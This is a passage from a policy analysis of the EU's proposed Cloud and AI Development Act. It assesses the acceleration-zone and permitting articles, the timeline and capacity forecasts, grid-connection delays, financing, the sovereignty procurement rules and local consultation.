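The ratings also involve a dispute over what counts as clean energy. Agence Europe's *Sustainability of data centres* reported that a July 2026 draft left open the possibility of including nuclear and geothermal energy in the calculations. Counting nuclear power as clean would favour sites in countries such as France without changing how much electricity they use.

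In the roadmap, the Commission also promised a model agreement between data-centre operators, energy companies and public authorities. It could cover flexible connections, additional clean generation and "use it or lose it" rules for reserved grid capacity. According to Conventus Law, fourteen European industry associations signed a declaration of intent when the Commission adopted the roadmap, and the planned agreements are voluntary. In November 2026 a leaked draft, probably of this model agreement, showed that the Commission would not force new green commitments on the industry (Euronews, *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments*, 2026).

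A voluntary agreement may still help, because an operator that offers flexibility in return for an earlier connection benefits from keeping its word. Operators have much less reason to pay for additional clean power or waste-heat pipes if competitors can refuse. The European Commission has said it will consider legislation if necessary, but more data centres will open without those requirements each year it waits.

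## Judging the law and the money meant to deliver it

### What the Act would do for a developer

Articles 10 to 15 of the European Commission's proposed Act deal with data-centre capacity. Every member state where companies are adding capacity would have to designate at least one acceleration zone, an area where data centres get faster permits, within six months of the law's entry into force. Before a developer could get a faster permit for a 100 MW data centre outside a Spanish city, for example, the Spanish government would have to designate a zone there.

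When choosing a zone, the government must consider the grid's present and future capacity, possible uses for waste heat and the availability of old industrial land, among other things, but it doesn't have to choose a site that does well on any of them. Article 10 also sets no minimum size, so one small site would be enough to comply.

Governments must also, "where appropriate", analyse the zones' energy needs and ensure that grid operators take the results into account in their investment plans. This could be the most useful provision, because a grid company could start reinforcing a line before any developer applies. But "where appropriate" leaves governments a lot of room to do nothing. Article 11 requires them to prevent speculative reservations within the zones, so companies with no plans to build should not be able to take the power before a developer who needs it.

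Article 12 lets the developer ask a single information point for help with every authorisation, including building permits, water and the grid connection. The information point can coordinate other authorities and follow up with them, but the article gives it no power to grant permits.

Most of the time saving would come from Article 13. The government carries out the planning and environmental assessments once for the whole zone and issues a baseline permit that covers all data centres there. Our developer then needs only the permits specific to its own installation, and the authorities must decide within 12 months of a complete application. A separate EU regulation, not yet law in June 2026, would also speed up environmental assessments for projects in the zones. But Article 13 sets no deadline for the baseline permit, and if an authority misses the 12-month limit, it faces no penalty and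 the developer does not get automatic approval.

Under Article 14, the Commission could designate a data centre as a strategic project if it met two of five criteria, such as helping to stabilise the grid or using chips made in the EU. The article provides no funding for designated projects. Article 15 requires the Commission to monitor computing capacity, demand and the gap between them, but it does not specify a unit of measurement or a base year.

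None of these articles makes the target binding. They set no capacity in gigawatts, no date for a tripling and no penalty for a country that builds too little. The tripling appears in the explanatory memorandum, which has no legal force. Article 7 requires national strategies with measures to support data-centre capacity, but it sets no figure either. Spain could designate its zone, open its information point and issue every permit on time, and still add no data-centre capacity.

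This does not match the Commission's own evidence. The option that European Commission staff rated best included deployment targets, and they listed greater certainty for investors among the benefits of clear EU-wide targets. Articles 10 to 15 will not give investors that certainty.

### How far the law has got

Parliament and the Council were still working on the proposed Act in November 2026. In July, the Socialists and Democrats had chosen Nicola Zingaretti as their shadow rapporteur, the member who follows a law for a political group (Magenta, *Zingaretti appointed S&D rapporteur on the European regulation on cloud computing*, 2026). On 11 November, Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026) reported that Parliament had presented a report on the Act. Members want the Act to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its tech industry grow (Euronews,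 *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure*, 2026). A week later, Parliament's research service still classed the Act as legislation in progress.

Ireland is steering the talks in the Council because it holds the presidency until the end of December 2026 (Telefónica, *Ireland’s Council of the EU Presidency (July–December 2026)*). Few governments know more about what happens when data centres need more power than the grid can supply.

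The three institutions have agreed to finish negotiations by the last quarter of 2027. European Commission staff allow another year for the measures to take effect, which would be in early 2029. If the Act enters into force in January 2029, governments have until July of that year to designate their zones. A developer who applied that month, with the baseline permit already in place, could wait until July 2030 for the remaining permits. If construction then took one to two years, the data centre would open between July 2031 and July 2032.

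Even with a start one year earlier, the first data centres to go through the whole procedure would open between mid-2030 and mid-2031. The Act can therefore add very little capacity by the end of 2030, although it could still make a difference by April 2032.

### Testing the forecast of 60 GW

The European Commission expects its preferred option to cut the time to build a data centre from 32 months to 18. It forecasts about 60 GW of capacity in 2036, compared with 42.5 GW without new policy.

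The shorter build time cannot explain that difference by itself. Opening every data centre 14 months sooner would bring the no-new-policy forecast forward by 14 months, which gives roughly 45 GW in 2036. The other 15 GW would have to come from projects that developers would not otherwise have built in the EU by then.

Easier permits might attract that many projects. But the Technopolis study's high scenario also ends at 60 GW, and European Commission staff based their estimates for the policy options on that study's scenarios. The high scenario depends on heavy investment in the grid, which Articles 10 to 15 do not fund.

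The preferred option's path to 2036 matters as much as its end point because the EU aims to triple capacity years earlier. The table compares three possible paths with the no-new-policy forecast. In the last column, the Act starts adding capacity in 2031, and its percentage effect grows evenly until 2036.

| Year | No new policy | Every data centre 14 months sooner | Steady growth to 60 GW | 60 GW, with extra capacity from 2031 |
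|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 31.3 GW | 34.4 GW | 29.3 GW | 33.4 GW |
| 2032 | 34.0 GW | 36.8 GW | 33.9 GW | 38.6 GW |
| 2033 | 36.4 GW | 38.9 GW | 39.1 GW | 43.9 GW |
| 2036 | 42.5 GW | 44.9 GW | 60 GW | 60 GW |

If capacity grew steadily from 12.4 GW to 60 GW, it would grow 15.4% a year and triple in 2033. But that path describes the Act's effect poorly, because it has less capacity in 2031 than the forecast without the Act. In the last column, which is more sensible, capacity triples to 37.2 GW between March and September 2032, depending on whether the annual figures describe the middle or the end of the year. So even if the Act eventually delivers everything the Commission expects, the EU would triple its capacity at about the time the latest deadline passes.

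The no-new-policy forecast is itself probably too high for 2030, and a lower starting point would push every date in the table back.

### When the grid takes longer than the permit

A developer usually needs a building and a grid connection before it can open a data centre. If it starts on both at the same time, the opening date depends on whichever takes longer. The next table shows how much a developer would gain from cutting the build time from 32 months to 18.

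| Wait for the grid connection | Opening date with a 32-month build | Opening date with an 18-month build | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | After 32 months | After 18 months | 14 months |
| 2 years | After 32 months | After 24 months | 8 months |
| 3 years | After 36 months | After 36 months | None |
| 7 years | After 84 months | After 84 months | None |

Grid connections in Spain, Italy and the main hubs usually take at least three years, so many developers there would get a permit under the Act but still be waiting for power, probably without having built anything.

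Faster permits can still help at old industrial sites that already have a grid connection, and an early permit could move a developer up the queue where grid companies favour projects that are ready to build. Articles 10 to 15 contain no right to a priority grid connection, although Jones Day tells its clients that the Act introduces such connections for projects that meet sustainability criteria. The information point may help with the application, but the developer still has to wait in the queue.

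For these reasons, the choice of zones will probably matter more than the 12-month limit. A developer could save years by building in a zone beside a substation with spare capacity, but could save no time in one chosen for its cheap land.

The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, unions and civil society, wants to strictly require network operators to state their available capacity within six months of a request. It also wants the Commission to assess whether electricity generation can keep pace with a tripling of data-centre capacity. The six-month rule would help developers find out sooner when they should look elsewhere, but it would not add any network capacity.

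### Three opinions from the Scrutiny Board

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments before the Commission makes a proposal. The Board's *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) shows that the Commission's staff needed three attempts to get their assessment approved.

The Board gave a negative first opinion on a draft from December 2025. It found that staff had not established why the EU has too little cloud capacity or why European providers had lost market share. It called the benefit-cost ratios "not plausible" and asked for economic modelling that others could verify. It also questioned why small European cloud providers would run much more efficient data centres than global hyperscalers.

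The second opinion, on a draft from February 2026, was also negative. The Board concluded that staff had not specified the main measures well enough to judge whether they would work, and appeared to have overestimated the benefits. The results seemed to depend on arbitrary assumptions, such as the increase in European providers' market share. A second negative opinion is normally final, and staff then need political guidance on whether to go ahead.

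The third opinion, in May 2026, was positive with comments. By then staff had replaced a single definition of sovereign cloud services with four levels, and some of the figures for wider economic benefits with a written description. The Board's remaining comments concerned public procurement, open-source software and the cost of moving public bodies' applications between providers.

The Board did not discuss the 60 GW forecast in any of its opinions, so its positive opinion should not be read as support for that figure. Most of its later criticism concerns sovereignty. In its final assessment, the European Commission still estimates that faster permits would save data-centre operators time worth €8 billion to €27 billion over ten years. The costs it lists for the same group of measures add up to less than €300 million. The ten years begin in 2027, although Commission staff do not expect the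 Act to take effect until 2029.

### Where €200 billion would come from

Jones Day puts the investment needed for the tripling at about €200 billion, most of it private. That is about €8 billion for each gigawatt of the 24.8 GW the EU would have to add, or €40 billion a year over five years and €29 billion a year over seven.

Private companies could afford this, since Roland Berger estimates that hyperscalers' capital spending in 2026 will be many times larger. Money will be a constraint mainly if companies can earn more, or get power sooner, on another continent.

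The €200 billion probably excludes much of the computing equipment. The EU's planned AI gigafactories suggest how much that equipment adds. The 2025 plan was for up to five sites costing €20 billion, and in November 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke of seven for about €30 billion. If each of a site's 100,000 or so chips draws 1.5 kW, including its share of the surrounding server, the site needs 150 MW and all seven need 1.05 GW. The seven sites would then cost almost €29 billion per gigawatt, more than three times the figure implied by Jones Day's estimate.

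At the gigafactories' cost per gigawatt, 24.8 GW would cost about €700 billion. The actual cost should be lower, because many of the new data centres will house ordinary servers. But in Technopolis's central scenario, reported by the European Commission, the share of capacity ready for dense AI equipment rises from 12% in 2025 to 64% in 2036. Customers pay for the chips in a colocation data centre, so the developer's budget may not include them, but someone must still fund them before the data centre can do any computing.

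The gigafactories would supply only about 4% of the added capacity, or nearly 6% assuming 2 kW per chip. They may matter a great deal to European companies that want to train large models, but the tripling depends on thousands of megawatts of commercial data centres being built elsewhere.

The European Economic and Social Committee wants the Act's financing "secured rather than assumed". It recommends protecting money for cloud and AI infrastructure in the EU's next long-term budget, and asks the Commission and the European Investment Bank to attract pension funds and other institutional investors. Public money would be most useful for things private investors have little reason to fund early, such as grid capacity in a zone with no customers yet.

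### Is the Act unfair to American companies?

The Act's most disputed part concerns which cloud services public bodies may buy. It would create four assurance levels. Providers would assess themselves for the first level and need an independent audit for the other three. Each member state would decide which level its public services require.

*Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) sets out the objection of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include large American technology companies. The European Parliament's research service reports that critics, mostly from outside the EU, consider the proposal discriminatory and worry about access to the European market.

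The rules treat companies differently depending on who controls them. Non-European providers can reach the first two levels but generally not the top two. The European Commission could open the third level to providers from a particular country, but only if that country cannot legally force them to disrupt their services and gives European providers equal access to its public contracts.

In the Commission's defence, its staff estimate that non-European providers could still serve 90% of the public sector's needs. That percentage is an assumption, and when the Scrutiny Board asked staff to discuss how representative it was, they added a clarifying sentence. Bitkom's *Cloud AI Development Act*, a position paper from the German digital industry association, welcomes the Act but calls for objective criteria and openness to trusted partners.

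The dispute over the sovereignty rules matters less to the tripling target than the amount of argument suggests. The rules restrict what public bodies buy, but the articles on acceleration zones set no ownership conditions, so an American company could build in a zone on the same terms as a French one. The risk is that US hyperscalers respond to the procurement rules by investing less in Europe. The Commission expects them to account for most of Europe's data-centre demand, so even a modest cut would be hard to replace.

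### Will expansion strengthen the hyperscalers?

Other critics have the opposite worry, that the Act will leave American providers as dominant as they are now. In Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion argue that the sovereignty rules are more likely to preserve the status quo than to help public buyers build up European alternatives. They object that the Commission describes dependence as a sovereignty problem but treats it as a matter of information security.

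The articles on capacity do little to address these concerns. Faster permits mainly benefit the companies that build the most data centres. The information points must pay particular attention to small and medium-sized companies, and using European chips can help a project qualify as strategic, but neither provision is likely to change who can afford a 100 MW data centre.

The forecasts don't settle the matter either. In the European Commission's yearly figures, hyperscalers' own sites grow from 5.0 GW in 2025 to 17.2 GW in 2036, but their share stays at 40.5% throughout, so the researchers evidently held it constant. Hyperscalers' real share of the computing is higher because they also rent colocation space.

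European providers also need data centres, and a shortage of space hurts small providers that rent it more than companies that can build their own. More capacity could therefore help European providers compete, but only if they can also win customers. For this reason, the procurement rules matter more than the permits for reducing dependence on foreign providers.

### What say local people would have

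EUDCA, the European data-centre operators' association, supports the acceleration zones because they would offer sites with key resources already in place. The zones would also move the main decision to an earlier stage, which could leave nearby residents with much less to contest by the time a developer presents a design. The government would complete the environmental and planning assessments before issuing the baseline permit, possibly before anyone knows which company will build there or what its data centre will look like.

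Under the European Commission's proposal, governments must involve local authorities when designating zones, and developers still need permits for their particular installations. But no article from 10 to 15 requires a town's consent. Planning authorities must consider making room for data centres in their plans, and projects get the highest national priority status available, which could weaken a town's position in a dispute. One listed task of the information points is to inform the public "with the aim of increasing public acceptance", and consultation that starts from that aim may not persuade many opponents.

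Supporters can reply that a single assessment of a whole zone may reveal more than separate assessments of each data centre. Ten data centres that each use a tolerable amount of water can together drain a small river, and a town that assesses them one by one may notice too late. This argument holds only if residents get a real chance to object when the government chooses the zone.

The European Economic and Social Committee wants governments to designate a zone only after assessing its effects on health, employment, energy and water. The European Committee of the Regions held its *Stakeholder consultation on Cloud and AI Development Act* as part of preparing a separate opinion on behalf of local and regional authorities. A fuller assessment would probably take longer than the six months governments have to designate their zones, so Parliament and the Council may have to choose between the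 assessment and the deadline. Skipping the assessment could cause a longer delay later if local authorities respond with moratoria, as they did around Amsterdam.
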